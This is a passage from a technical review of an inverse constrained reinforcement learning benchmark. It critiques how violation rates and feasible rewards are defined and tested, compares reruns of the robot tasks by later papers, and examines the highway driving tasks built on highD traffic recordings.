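Liu and colleagues compute the violation rate per episode, so an episode counts as a violation if even one time step breaks the constraint. *ILCL* (2025), which infers constraints written in temporal logic, uses the same definition. Other papers use the same name for a rate per time step. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* divides the number of violating steps by the total number of steps, and Anwar and colleagues also report violations per time step.

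Counting violations per step instead of per episode can change the reported rate a hundredfold. If the robot crosses the limit halfway through four of ten 100-step episodes, the rate per episode is 40%. The rate per step is 20% if the robot stays on the wrong side until the end of each of those episodes, and 0.4% if it returns after a single step.

Feasible reward has an ambiguity within the benchmark itself. Liu and colleagues define it in their text as the reward that an agent collects before violating any constraint. In the captions to their training curves and detailed results, they describe it as the reward from trajectories without a violation. The second description can mean an average over the clean episodes alone, or an average over all episodes in which violators score zero. With one point per step, the ten episodes give three different scores:

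| Rule | Calculation | Feasible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Count reward up to the first violation | (6 × 100 + 4 × 50) / 10 | 80 |
| Average over clean episodes only | (6 × 100) / 6 | 100 |
| Give violating episodes zero | (6 × 100) / 10 | 60 |

Averaging over clean episodes is the most misleading of the three, since a policy that violated the limit in nine episodes out of ten would still score 100. Counting up to the violation is more sensible, but it barely lowers the score of a robot that crosses the limit late, such as at step 99.

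Liu and colleagues probably counted each run's reward up to the violation. On Biased Pendulum, GACL violated the constraint in every run but still has a feasible reward of 0.85. Averaging only the runs without violations would leave nothing to average, and scoring runs with violations as zero would give exactly zero. Since every step earns at least 0.1, a reward of 0.85 also means that the cart must cross the limit after about eight steps at most, on average.

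### The results

The table gives the feasible reward and, after the slash, the violation rate.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 3,478 / 0% | 870 / 47% | 3,025 / 40% | 3,806 / 0% |
| Blocked Ant | 7,214 / 0% | 11,956 / 0% | 8,546 / 0% | 13,670 / 2% |
| Biased Pendulum | 0.85 / 100% | 5.73 / 58% | 1.02 / 73% | 6.64 / 39% |
| Blocked Walker | 28 / 0% | 49 / 0% | 127 / 19% | 93 / 7% |
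| Blocked Swimmer | 578 / 42% | 142 / 84% | 64 / 88% | 191 / 59% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that VICRL generally does best, although MECL collects more reward than VICRL on Walker and GACL beats VICRL on both measures on Swimmer. They attribute VICRL's low violation rates to its conservative policy, which has to satisfy all the sampled constraints. That may well be true, but a conservative policy is weak evidence that the learned constraint is accurate. In the same paper's small grid world, VICRL usually marked too many cells as constrained.

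On Ant and Walker, GACL never violates the limit and has the lowest reward of the four methods. A robot has to travel three units in the wrong direction to break these limits, so one that hardly moves, or falls over at once, has a violation rate of zero without having learned anything about the constraint. GACL's per-step penalty may contribute to this result on Walker, where an episode ends when the robot loses its balance, because falling early also stops the penalties. The same could be true of the pendulum, where the reward for balancing to the right of zero is 0.1 per step and the penalty from an undecided discriminator is 0.69.

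All four methods score poorly on Biased Pendulum. A safe run can earn up to 100 points, and a cart that balanced at X ≥ 0 for 100 steps would earn 10 without a violation, but none of the methods averages even 10. VICRL averages 6.64 over all runs, 61% of which have no violation. If the scores count reward up to the violation, those clean runs earned fewer than 11 points each on average, so they either ended early or stayed mostly where the reward is low.

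These results differ from the original ones on the same two robots, which is a reason for caution. Anwar and colleagues found that MECL and GACL (under other names) both reached the expert's level on Half-Cheetah and Ant, while the binary classifier did much worse. The benchmark uses the same limit of −3, but MECL violates it in 40% of Half-Cheetah runs and the binary classifier comes second on Ant. Something other than the method, perhaps the demonstrations or the training settings, evidently has a large effect on the score.

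### Five trained policies, a hundred runs each

Liu and colleagues trained every method five times, with five random seeds. To test whether a method differs from VICRL, they took the policies trained with one seed and compared 100 runs of each with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. They did this for each seed and averaged the five p-values. (They give the number of runs as 100 for the main results and 50 for the detailed versions, although the figures are the same.)

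The test, based on a hundred runs of each trained policy, can show convincingly that two policies differ, but not that one method tends to produce better policies than the other. For that comparison, each method has only five data points, one per trained policy. With five pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value that a Wilcoxon signed-rank test can produce is 2/32, or 0.0625, so no difference could have passed the usual threshold of 0.05. An unpaired rank test on five policies against five can go as low as 2/252, or about 0.008, but only if every policy from one method beats every policy from the other.

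Averaging the p-values is also a problem, because the average is not itself a valid p-value. Doubling the average gives a valid one. For the difference in reward between MECL and VICRL, doubling raises the value from 0.041 to 0.082 on Half-Cheetah and from 0.029 to 0.058 on Walker. Neither difference is then significant, even if the test is only used to compare individual policies.

Some of the p-values are also hard to reconcile with the violation rates. On Walker, GACL and BC2L both have a violation rate of 0%, and VICRL has 7%. If neither GACL nor BC2L ever violated the limit, both tests would compare the same VICRL runs with a hundred zeros and return the same p-value. The reported p-values are 0.077 for GACL and about 0.0000001 for BC2L, so only BC2L counts as significantly safer than VICRL. A violation or two hidden by rounding could explain this, because the p-values are averaged over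 seeds and one high value can outweigh several tiny ones. On Half-Cheetah, BC2L's violation rate is marked as significantly different even though its averaged p-value is 0.079.

The averaged p-value for MECL's violation rate on Half-Cheetah is 1.52 × 10⁻²³. With the usual normal approximation, this is the smallest value the test can return for 100 pairs of yes-or-no outcomes, and it requires MECL to violate the limit in all 100 runs and VICRL in none. An average can equal the smallest possible value only if every number in it does, yet MECL violated the limit in only 40% of runs overall. The simplest explanation is that two of the five MECL policies violated it in every run and the other three never did. For those three, the two methods' outcomes are identical, so the test has no differences to rank and those seeds drop out of the average. The spread that Liu and colleagues print next to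 the rate, 0.24, also fits this explanation. It equals the variance of such a pattern, 0.4 × 0.6, whereas the standard deviation would be 0.49.

If this is right, the 40% is how often MECL's training fails on this task, not how often any single MECL policy is unsafe. Three of the five policies would be perfectly safe and two would be useless, and a user who does not already know the true limit cannot tell which are which from the violation rate.

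### Noisy dynamics and violating demonstrations

In another series of tests, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the robot's state at every step, with standard deviations of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The methods generally performed well until the standard deviation reached 0.1. MECL and BC2L even benefited from moderate noise because, according to Liu and colleagues, noise leads to stricter constraint functions and therefore to fewer violations.

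Here the score improves for a reason that has little to do with recovery. Adding noise did not make the true limit stricter, so a learned constraint that grows because of noise may be becoming less accurate. The violation rate still falls, and the lost reward may be small if the robot does not need the extra forbidden states.

The same amount of noise affects some tasks much more than others. In Half-Cheetah, the robot starts about three units from the limit, so a disturbance of 0.01 per step is minor. In Biased Pendulum, the safe band with full reward is 0.005 wide. If the cart's position receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, even a controller that knows the true limit and aims for the middle of the band will miss the band on most steps. Violations under such noise would therefore not be evidence against the learned constraint. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes later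 tests on Half-Cheetah, Ant and the Walker with the limited thigh angle. These tests use other kinds of disturbance, including adversarial noise, which is chosen to do as much harm as possible.

In the second series, Liu and colleagues made the expert take random actions during recording, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrated trajectories broke the limit. As the share of violating demonstrations grew, violation rates rose and feasible rewards fell. GACL and BC2L deteriorated most. MECL was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. On Half-Cheetah, it had less room to worsen because it already violated the limit in 40% of runs with clean demonstrations.

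These tests separate imitation from recovery more clearly than the main results do. When 80% of the demonstrations contain a violation, a policy that reproduces them has a violation rate of 80%. To do better, a learner has to treat some of the demonstrated behaviour as mistakes. None of the four methods can identify these mistakes well, because each uses the expert's trajectories as examples of allowed behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest soft constraints as a promising direction, where experts follow the rules only with a certain probability. However, if most experts violate a constraint, the demonstrations alone may support the conclusion that it does not exist.

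### Wrong limits with perfect scores

With clean demonstrations and no noise, VICRL and GACL both have a violation rate of 0% on Half-Cheetah. They could achieve this without finding the limit at −3, because once the robot runs forwards, the exact location of a limit behind it no longer affects its behaviour. A learner that has placed the limit at −0.5 will still train a policy that runs forwards, collects the full reward and never goes near −3, so it will score as well as a learner with the exact limit.

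An error in the other direction can also go unnoticed. With a learned limit of −10, the robot has ten units of room behind it and unlimited room ahead. If running forwards for the whole episode earns more reward than running backwards for ten units and then turning, a well-trained policy runs forwards and the lax limit does no harm.

The learner may also pick the wrong variable. A Half-Cheetah's state has 18 components, and a rule against moving backwards produces the same forward-running policy as a rule against being behind X = −3. The two rules have different effects on other tasks. A robot at X = 50 that has to fetch something at X = 40 can do so under the true position limit but not under the rule against backward motion.

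In practice, learned constraints are sometimes in the wrong place. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) assumes that the constraint is a threshold on a single coordinate, so the learner only has to infer its value. It measures the squared error between the inferred and true thresholds on versions of Half-Cheetah and Ant. Its method, which uses preferences between demonstrations, came very close to the true threshold. The soft-constraint method used for comparison tended to put the threshold close to the states where the demonstrations started. In any task where the robot runs away from the threshold, the violation rate would have shown little sign of this error.

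Biased Pendulum is a much better test of location. A learned limit of −0.005 keeps the cart out of the band that gives the full reward, so the feasible reward falls. A learned limit of −0.05 lets the cart choose any position between −0.05 and −0.01 for the same reward, but only an eighth of that range is safe. Errors in either direction therefore tend to affect the score. A policy that reaches nearly 100 points without violations would have to come from a constraint that is roughly right, at least near the band. No method comes close in the benchmark's results, so in practice the task mostly shows that all four fail. The task can also be read as less demanding than Liu and colleagues intended. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which reuses it, describes the aim as balancing to the right of the origin for lower reward and lower cost, which a learner can do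 by forbidding everything to the left of zero.

The later speed limits share the pendulum's advantage. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the Ant and Walker tasks with a speed limit, the reward grows with forward speed, which the constraint caps, so an agent that improves its reward moves towards the limit. With a limit of 0.5, the best allowed policy moves the Ant at just under 0.5. If the learned limit is 0.3, the Ant is too slow and loses reward, and if it is 0.7, the Ant breaks the true limit. The expert's demonstrations also contain many steps close to the true limit, so the learner can infer from them which speeds are allowed.

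### When the constraint is right and the policy is wrong

A bad score can also be misleading, since Liu and colleagues caution that a policy may not match the expert even when the learned constraint it was trained on matches the true one. PPO-Lagrange and similar methods are sensitive to the learning rate and the starting value of the penalty weight, and they do not guarantee that the policy will satisfy its constraint. More careful algorithms exist, but Liu and colleagues expect them to be too slow for a loop that retrains the policy repeatedly.

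The high violation rates on Biased Pendulum are hard to interpret because keeping a cart within a band 0.005 wide while balancing a pole is difficult even for an agent that knows exactly where the band is. The expert is a useful comparison because it was trained with PPO-Lagrange on the true constraint. If fresh, unfiltered runs of the expert violate the limit nearly as often as the learner's, the training algorithm is probably the cause. If the expert hardly ever violates it, the learned constraint is more likely to be at fault, although a single unlucky training run could still be responsible.

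Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmark uses mainly linear constraints. Each of the five position limits compares one coordinate to one number, which is the simplest possible form. The learner is not given this form and has to find the relevant coordinate, one of 113 on the Ant. But a good result on such limits is no evidence that a method could recover a curved boundary, or a rule in which the safe speed depends on the position.

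The most direct evidence about recovery in the robot suite comes from Liu and colleagues' plots for VICRL. For each task, they vary the X-coordinate, average over the other state components, and plot the learned cost as a curve beside a histogram of the positions the robot visited during testing. On Half-Cheetah, a steep rise in cost at −3 means the learner has found the limit, while a rise at −0.5 means it has found only the right direction. The histogram shows how much of the curve falls within the visited positions, since the network is extrapolating far from them.

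They did not turn these curves into a score or publish them for the other three methods. A simple score would be the distance between the true limit and the point where the learned cost passes 0.5. For Half-Cheetah, this distance would distinguish a learned limit of −0.5 from one of −3, which the violation rate and the feasible reward cannot do.

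## Reruns of the robot suite

Researchers have retrained the benchmark's baselines on the same robots in several later papers, usually to compare them with a new method. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) removed the constraint-enforcing step from the learning loop, ran ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead, and got scores that were as good or better. IRL usually learns a whole reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, but here it learns only the part that must be subtracted from the known reward.

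### Absorbing the penalty weight

Most ICL methods nest three searches: one for a cost function, one for the penalty weight $\lambda$ and one for a policy. Building on Kim and colleagues, Hugessen and colleagues write this as

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}_c}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \Big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\Big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert, $\mathcal{F}_c$ is the class of cost functions the learner may choose from, and $J(\pi,f)$ is the total of $f$ that policy $\pi$ collects on average. Their theorem states that fixing $\lambda$ at 1 leaves the value of this game unchanged if the class is closed under scaling. That means that whenever the class contains $c$, it also contains $\lambda c$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$.

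Setting $\lambda=1$ in the full game gives the simplified one, so the full game does at least as well. Conversely, the product of any weight and cost function from the full game is itself an allowed cost function in the simplified game, so the simplified game does at least as well as the full one.

In the earlier example of two paths worth 10 and 9, the penalty on the better path has to exceed 1. A learner with a separate weight could learn a cost of 0.5 and a weight of 3, which gives a penalty of 1.5. Without the weight, a network with unbounded outputs can learn a cost of 1.5 directly. If the network's outputs are capped at 1, as they are in MECL, it needs the separate weight because no output is large enough on its own.

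The theorem's second part is that solving a suitable IRL problem also solves the constraint-learning problem, but this result requires stronger assumptions. Rewards and costs must come from the same vector space of functions, each a weighted sum of fixed features. A vector space also contains negative costs, which are bonuses, so a "constraint" from this class could attract the agent to some states.

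Neither part guarantees that the learner will find the true constraint. The bracket is never positive once the best policy has been chosen, and it reaches zero whenever the expert is optimal for $r-\lambda c$. With $\lambda=1$ and $c=r$, the penalised reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal and the game has its best possible value. This useless cost function is therefore a solution under the theorem. In practice, the learner also gets a bonus for random behaviour, so with $c=r$ it would act randomly and stop matching the expert, which would prompt further changes to the cost.

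### Results on the five tasks

Hugessen and colleagues trained each version of their method with five seeds for 5 million steps per task. They ran five test episodes every 5,000 steps and scored the last 50 episodes, which cover only the final 1% of training. They divided feasible rewards by the expert's and combined the five tasks using four statistics: the mean, the median, the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the runs) and the optimality gap (the average shortfall from a target score). They computed 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which recomputes a statistic on many random resamples of the runs.

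They ran MECL and GACL with Liu and colleagues' code and settings. They tested two versions of their own method: a basic version, IRL-Base, and IRL-Plus, which includes all their modifications.

| Comparison | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| IRL-Base against MECL | Generally higher, not always significantly | Significantly lower on three of four statistics |
| IRL-Base against GACL | No significant difference | Generally lower |
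| IRL-Plus against MECL | Significantly higher on all four | Significantly lower on three of four |
| IRL-Plus against GACL | Significantly higher on most, but not the median | Significantly lower on most, but not the median |

The advantage is less clear on individual tasks. In three of the five, at least one IRL version earned clearly more feasible reward than MECL with a similar violation rate. In the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped. Because there were five IRL versions, IRL had several chances to outperform MECL on each task.

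The comparison also leaves out VICRL, on the grounds that it adds Bayesian inference, which the paper does not study. The original violation rates, averaged over the five tasks, are 21% for VICRL, 28% for GACL and 44% for MECL. Beating MECL therefore does not show that IRL beats the best method in the benchmark.

The interquartile mean can also miss safety violations. If one of five policies breaks the limit in every episode and the other four never do, the mean violation rate is 20% but the interquartile mean is zero. The combined results include the ordinary mean too, but the results for individual tasks use only the interquartile mean.

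### Demonstrations that break the limit

Liu and colleagues found GACL especially vulnerable to violating demonstrations and MECL the most robust, which suggested that the constrained step might be worthwhile. Hugessen and colleagues repeated the test on Half-Cheetah, with violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations. GACL collected no feasible reward. IRL-Plus collected more than MECL in all three cases, though the difference was significant only at 20%. IRL-Plus and MECL both had violation rates near zero, so the weakness seems specific to GACL and not a general problem with IRL.

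The near-zero rates also show that neither method simply copied the demonstrations. But Half-Cheetah is a weak test of whether the methods identified the mistakes, because here too a learner that runs forwards avoids the limit without having learned where it is.

### The modification that mattered most

IRL-Base clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20. This keeps the cost from becoming a bonus, but it breaks the theorem's scaling condition, and a clipped output gives the network no gradient to learn from. IRL-Plus uses a leaky ReLU output instead, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. It also adds a penalty on the squared cost of the expert's own steps, known as L2 regularisation. The cost network then minimises

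$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[c(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[c(s,a)]+0.1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[c(s,a)^2].$$

(The paper's formula for the loss has the first two terms the other way round, but its algorithm uses this order, which makes the expert's behaviour cheap.)

Replacing clipping with L2 regularisation improved the results far more than any other change, with the largest gain on Walker. It raised feasible reward significantly on three of the four statistics. Violations also rose slightly, but not significantly.

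This improvement in the score has little to do with recovering the right constraint. The penalty applies only to states the expert visited, and Hugessen and colleagues deliberately let the cost grow everywhere else. Anwar and colleagues' regulariser, by contrast, was meant to keep the whole constraint small. Apart from a little weight decay, nothing in IRL-Plus discourages constraints that forbid large areas the expert had no reason to visit, and the benchmark's two measures would rarely detect this.

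The other two modifications change only how the policy learns. The first gives reward and cost separate critics, which are networks that predict future totals, so that the changing cost does not disturb what the agent has learned about the fixed reward. The second periodically resets the last layer of a network, because networks trained for a long time on early data can become slow to adapt. Neither helped on its own once L2 regularisation was used. Together they helped slightly overall, and more on Half-Cheetah and the pendulum, although results varied widely between seeds.

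### Can the learned cost be reused?

Hugessen and colleagues claim that nothing is lost in transfer. Their method learns the cost as a penalty, but a user can treat it as a constraint in a new task, with a new penalty weight that adjusts automatically. This would answer the earlier objection that a learned penalty can fail when the rewards change. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also raises that objection, but neither paper tests its argument with a transfer experiment.

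Hugessen and colleagues write that their cost function is equivalent, up to a multiplicative constant, to one learned with the constrained step. Their theorem does not establish this either. They prove only that the two problems have the same optimal value. Many cost functions can reach that value, so the two methods may find different ones, and these may behave differently elsewhere.

A constraint also needs a threshold, which IRL does not learn. If the user sets it to zero, a small error that gives a harmless state a cost of 0.01 is enough to forbid that state, though it would hardly affect a policy that treats the cost as a penalty. A higher threshold would allow the state, but might also allow a brief visit to one that really is forbidden.

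Other work gives reasons to test the claim before relying on it. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) reports that a mismatch between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints much less reliable. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds a trade-off between reducing complexity and generalising.

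### How much of the score is policy training?

Hugessen and colleagues changed the policy optimiser along with the constraint learning. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience and keeps learning from it, while the benchmark's PPO learns from recent runs of the current policy. Their policy networks were also larger, with layers of 256 units instead of 64. They acknowledge that they cannot conclude that IRL is strictly better because of these differences.

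A fairer comparison would use SAC for both approaches. The researchers tried this by building a version of MECL with SAC and testing six combinations of learning rates for 3 million steps each, but none worked consistently across the tasks. This could mean that the constrained step makes training fragile, which would support their case for removing it, or that the SAC version needed more work. Kim and colleagues did get a similar method to work with SAC, with additions such as alternating between constraint learning and direct imitation of the expert. The reverse test, running the IRL method with PPO, is missing.

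The size of the rewards also indicates how much policy training matters. Hugessen and colleagues plot their scores for individual tasks, so the table uses the highest labelled value on each reward axis. These values indicate only the order of magnitude, because each axis has to fit all the methods and their error bars.

| Task | Best original score | Top of axis, final scores | Top of axis, SAC version of MECL in training |
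|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 3,806 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Ant | 13,670 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Pendulum | 6.64 | 30 | 10 |
| Walker | 127 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Swimmer | 578 | 600 | 250 |

Scores on Ant and Swimmer have similar scales in both papers, but the scale on Walker is more than ten times larger in the rerun. Even the SAC version of MECL, which Hugessen and colleagues regard as a failure, has training curves on Walker that far exceed every score in the original table.

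A better constraint can hardly explain this, because the true limit only keeps the Walker from going more than three units backwards, and the original methods already obeyed it in 81% to 100% of episodes. Their robots scored so little because they barely walked. MECL led VICRL 127 to 93 on this task, but neither robot had learned to walk, so the lead is almost no evidence of which method learned the better constraint.

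Subramanian and colleagues got a Walker moving without SAC. They trained with PPO-Lagrange and reached reward targets of up to 2,000. Their episodes last up to 1,000 steps instead of 500, but at a constant walking speed that would only double the reward. Some other difference in training or in the task must account for most of the gap.

### Do the baseline scores agree?

Subramanian and colleagues used the five robots to test a method called CA-ICRL. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method tries to learn a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. The researchers ran each experiment with 50 training seeds, ten times as many as Liu and colleagues used, which makes their comparisons between methods much more convincing.

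Their tasks are harder to compare with the originals because they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the robot's state at every step. This is twice the level at which performance deteriorated in the benchmark's own tests. On the pendulum, if the noise applies to the cart's position, a cart that would otherwise end a step 0.2 to the right of the limit has a 16% chance of ending it on the wrong side, so high violation rates are almost inevitable.

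The reward may also differ. The paper says the Half-Cheetah earns a positive reward for moving forwards and a negative one for moving backwards, whereas the original reward ignores direction. With a signed reward, an agent trained without the constraint would run forwards anyway, so the constraint would not change the best policy. The description may be imprecise, since the paper also says that its settings are very similar to the benchmark's.

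*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) and the paper on model misspecification also add noise to the dynamics of these robots. The noise makes these different tasks, so their baseline scores cannot confirm or refute the original numbers.

The table shows how MECL did in each setting. The original scores again give feasible reward and violation rate.

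| Source | Setup | Result for MECL |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | PPO-Lagrange, 5 seeds, no noise | Half-Cheetah 3,025 / 40%; Ant 8,546 / 0%; Pendulum 1.02 / 73%; Walker 127 / 19%; Swimmer 64 / 88% |
| Hugessen and colleagues | Benchmark's code and settings, 5 seeds | Less reward and generally more violations than IRL-Plus over the whole suite |
| Hugessen and colleagues | Own version with SAC, 3 million steps | No setting works consistently |
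| Subramanian and colleagues | PPO-Lagrange, 50 seeds, noise of 0.2 | Less reward and more violations than CA-ICRL; not significant on the pendulum |
| *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | No noise | Less reward and more violations than the paper's method on Half-Cheetah, Walker, pendulum and Swimmer |

The reruns agree that MECL can be beaten and that the pendulum is difficult. The evidence that MECL can be beaten is weak, because every rerun comes from a paper promoting its own method, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the competing ones.

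GACL's results seem to have changed between papers. In the original table, it never breaks the limit on Half-Cheetah, Ant or Walker, so no method could have fewer violations there. Yet Subramanian and colleagues report significantly fewer violations for CA-ICRL on all three, and *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports fewer for its own method on Half-Cheetah and Walker. If these comparisons include GACL, it must have broken the limit in both reruns. The noise could explain this in Subramanian and colleagues' rerun, but not in the other, where the dynamics are deterministic.

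### Checking the constraint itself

Two of the papers also test the learned constraint more directly. Subramanian and colleagues simulated 500 trajectories, half of which obeyed the true limit, and used the constraint networks of CA-ICRL and VICRL to estimate the probability that each trajectory was allowed. They computed the expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the share of correct predictions. CA-ICRL had a lower error on four robots and a similar one on the pendulum.

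A well-calibrated network can still be inaccurate. A network that gives every trajectory a probability just above 0.5 classifies all 500 as allowed and gets half of them right, so its calibration error is almost zero even though it has learned nothing about the limit. The same test could provide the share of trajectories classified correctly, which would be more informative, especially for trajectories that come close to the limit.

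Gaurav and colleagues compared learned and true constraints on Anwar and colleagues' original Half-Cheetah and Ant tasks. They measured the squared error of the learned constraint and the difference between the places the learner and the expert visit. On Half-Cheetah, MECL matched the expert's behaviour more closely, but Gaurav and colleagues' method learned the more accurate constraint. They suggest that a better algorithm for training the policy could remove this discrepancy.

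On Ant, they report that the older method "completely fails to recover a reasonable constraint", while theirs found a nearly correct one. In the benchmark, MECL has a violation rate of 0% on Ant. The two results come from different training runs, so the benchmark's MECL may have learned a good constraint, but its violation rate is not evidence that it did.

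## Simulated highway driving with imposed limits

The benchmark also has two highway driving tasks, one with a speed limit hidden from the learner and one with a hidden minimum distance to other cars. Liu and colleagues call these tasks realistic because the traffic around the learner's car reproduces real traffic filmed on German motorways. The demonstrations, however, come from trained agents obeying limits that Liu and colleagues chose.

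### The drone recordings

The traffic comes from a dataset called highD. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018, *The highD Dataset*) recorded it by flying a camera drone next to motorways at six sites around Cologne in 2017 and 2018. They made 60 recordings totalling 16.5 hours, each covering about 420 metres of road with two or three lanes each way. Software located every vehicle in every frame, 25 times a second, with an average error of less than 3 cm in each direction. The drone is hard to see from a passing car, so the drivers behaved as they normally would.

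The dataset contains about 110,000 vehicles, including 20,000 trucks. Average speeds cluster around 80 km/h (22 m/s) for trucks and 120 km/h (33 m/s) for cars. Half of the vehicles are in view for less than 13.6 seconds. The team flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm, so the recordings don't show how drivers adjust to rain or darkness. They include some bad driving, mainly tailgating and risky lane changes.

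### One controlled car in recorded traffic

Liu and colleagues divided the recordings into 3,041 scenarios, each shorter than 1,000 time steps, or 40 seconds at the original frame rate. In each episode, the agent controls a random car in a random scenario. The agent has to reach a destination in time without leaving the road, hitting another vehicle or breaking the hidden limit.

An existing toolkit collects the features the agent observes. In *CommonRoad-RL*, Wang, Krasowski and Althoff turned the same recordings into driving tasks. They picked a recorded vehicle, used its first and last states as the start and goal, and deleted it from the traffic so that the agent could take its place.

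At each step, the agent receives 76 features and chooses two control values. The toolkit's features include the car's own speed, its distance from the lane markings and the goal, the time remaining, and the distances and relative speeds of nearby vehicles. The hidden limits are a maximum speed of 40 m/s (144 km/h) and a minimum distance of 20 m. As in the robot tasks, each limit is a fixed threshold on one quantity.

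The surrounding cars almost certainly do not react to the controlled one. Wang and colleagues describe the traffic in their toolkit as deterministic and list closed-loop simulation, in which other vehicles could respond, as a future feature. Liu and colleagues write that they construct the scene by following the other vehicles' trajectories. Reactive traffic was available elsewhere in the same project. In December 2020, CommonRoad released more than 1,800 interactive scenarios that run through the traffic simulator SUMO.

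Because replayed cars don't react to the controlled car, an ordinary manoeuvre can cause a crash. Suppose the controlled car and a car 24 m behind it are both travelling at 30 m/s. If the controlled car slows to 27 m/s, a human driver behind it would slow down too, but the replayed car continues at 30 m/s and hits it after eight seconds. Slowing down is often the best way to obey either limit, so an agent in replayed traffic can crash while trying to obey them.

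Liu and colleagues call the environment stochastic because human drivers behave differently and because every reset selects a new scenario at random. If the traffic is replayed, the other cars' movements are fixed once a scenario begins. The agent still cannot predict them reliably, because it is not told which recording is playing and observes only the area around its car.

### Recorded traffic, generated demonstrations

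The environment combines recorded and artificial elements:

| Element | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Road layout | Recorded |
| Movements of the other vehicles | Recorded, and apparently replayed without reactions |
| Starting speed of the controlled car | Recorded |
| Driving in the demonstrations | PPO-Lagrange agents trained with the true limit |
| Speed and distance limits | Chosen by Liu and colleagues |

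As in the rest of the benchmark, Liu and colleagues generated the demonstrations because nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers obey. Later in the paper, however, they write that the environment tests whether an agent can drive safely by following "the constraints learned from human drivers' trajectories". The survey by Liu and colleagues similarly describes the objective as finding out whether an agent can infer the constraints that human drivers obey, then lists the same imposed limits of 40 m/s and 20 m. These descriptions are misleading, because a learner that solved both tasks perfectly would recover two numbers that the experimenters picked and learn nothing about the limits that human drivers set themselves.

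The human limits that interest Liu and colleagues are also more complicated than the imposed ones. For example, people keep a larger distance from trucks and drive more slowly on crowded roads. In the survey's example of merging onto a highway, the right distance is smaller in slow, dense traffic and larger in bad weather. The imposed limits are the same for every vehicle and in all traffic conditions, so a method could recover both without being able to represent a rule that depends on context.

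### Choosing limits that agents can obey

Liu and colleagues first tested stricter speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s (108 and 126 km/h), which they considered more realistic because they are closer to the legal limits in most countries. But the controlled car starts at a speed calculated from the recordings, and in many scenarios this is already above 35 m/s. Such an episode counts as a violation from the first step, however well the agent drives afterwards. Violation rates were therefore high even for PPO-Lagrange agents that were given the limit.

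They attribute the high speeds to the absence of a speed limit on German highways. Some sites may have had limits, though, since Krajewski and colleagues annotated the speed limits on each lane by hand. Where a limit was posted, the dataset contains a real rule that drivers were supposed to follow, although not all of them will have done so.

Liu and colleagues tried distance limits of 40 and 60 m. The 60 m limit follows from the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front, because the average speed in the recordings is around 30 m/s. Agents that knew these limits frequently drove off the road to keep the required gap, so Liu and colleagues settled on 20 m, which is only two thirds of a second at 30 m/s.

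Replayed traffic may partly explain why the larger distances failed. Suppose the controlled car is 5 m long and starts between two cars that are 50 m apart. Keeping 40 m from the car in front leaves 5 m behind it. A real driver behind would probably drop back, but a replayed car follows its recorded path. A distance of 60 m would not fit in the gap.

The rewards could have the same effect. By default, the toolkit gives 50 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 50 for a collision, 20 for leaving the road and 10 for running out of time. Liu and colleagues do not list their reward values, but they may have kept these defaults and ended the episode when the car left the road. In that case, if PPO-Lagrange subtracted 0.5 points for each step spent too close to another car, a car would lose 100 points over 200 such steps (8 seconds). It would then total −50 even if it reached the goal, compared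 with −20 if it had left the road immediately.

Rejecting limits that even an informed agent cannot obey is reasonable, because if the expert fails, there are few good demonstrations, and a learner's failure is weak evidence about its constraint. But this selection removes the situations in which a driver has to weigh a rule against the surrounding traffic. Human drivers in dense traffic often cannot keep two seconds apart, and constraint learning from real driving would have to explain how they compromise. The final limits reflect what PPO-Lagrange could satisfy in this simulator and are not estimates of how people drive.

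Liu and colleagues could have solved the speed problem less drastically by keeping the limit at 35 m/s and either leaving out the scenarios that start above it or giving the agent time to slow down before counting violations. A car braking gently, at 2 m/s², takes 1.5 seconds to slow from 38 to 35 m/s.

Starting conditions may still affect the results with the final limits. If a car starts above 40 m/s, or less than 20 m from another car, the episode counts as a violation for every method. The expert also fails in these scenarios, and Liu and colleagues exclude failed runs from the demonstrations. The learner may therefore often encounter dense traffic that the demonstrations rarely show. Because the methods treat states that only the learner visits as likely violations, they could infer that being in dense traffic is itself forbidden.

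### Violation rates and rewards

The table shows each method's violation rate and feasible reward. The numbers after the ± signs are the standard deviations that Liu and colleagues report.

| Method | Speed: violations | Speed: reward | Distance: violations | Distance: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% ± 9 | −19.1 ± 3.0 | 19% ± 11 | −17.0 ± 3.3 |
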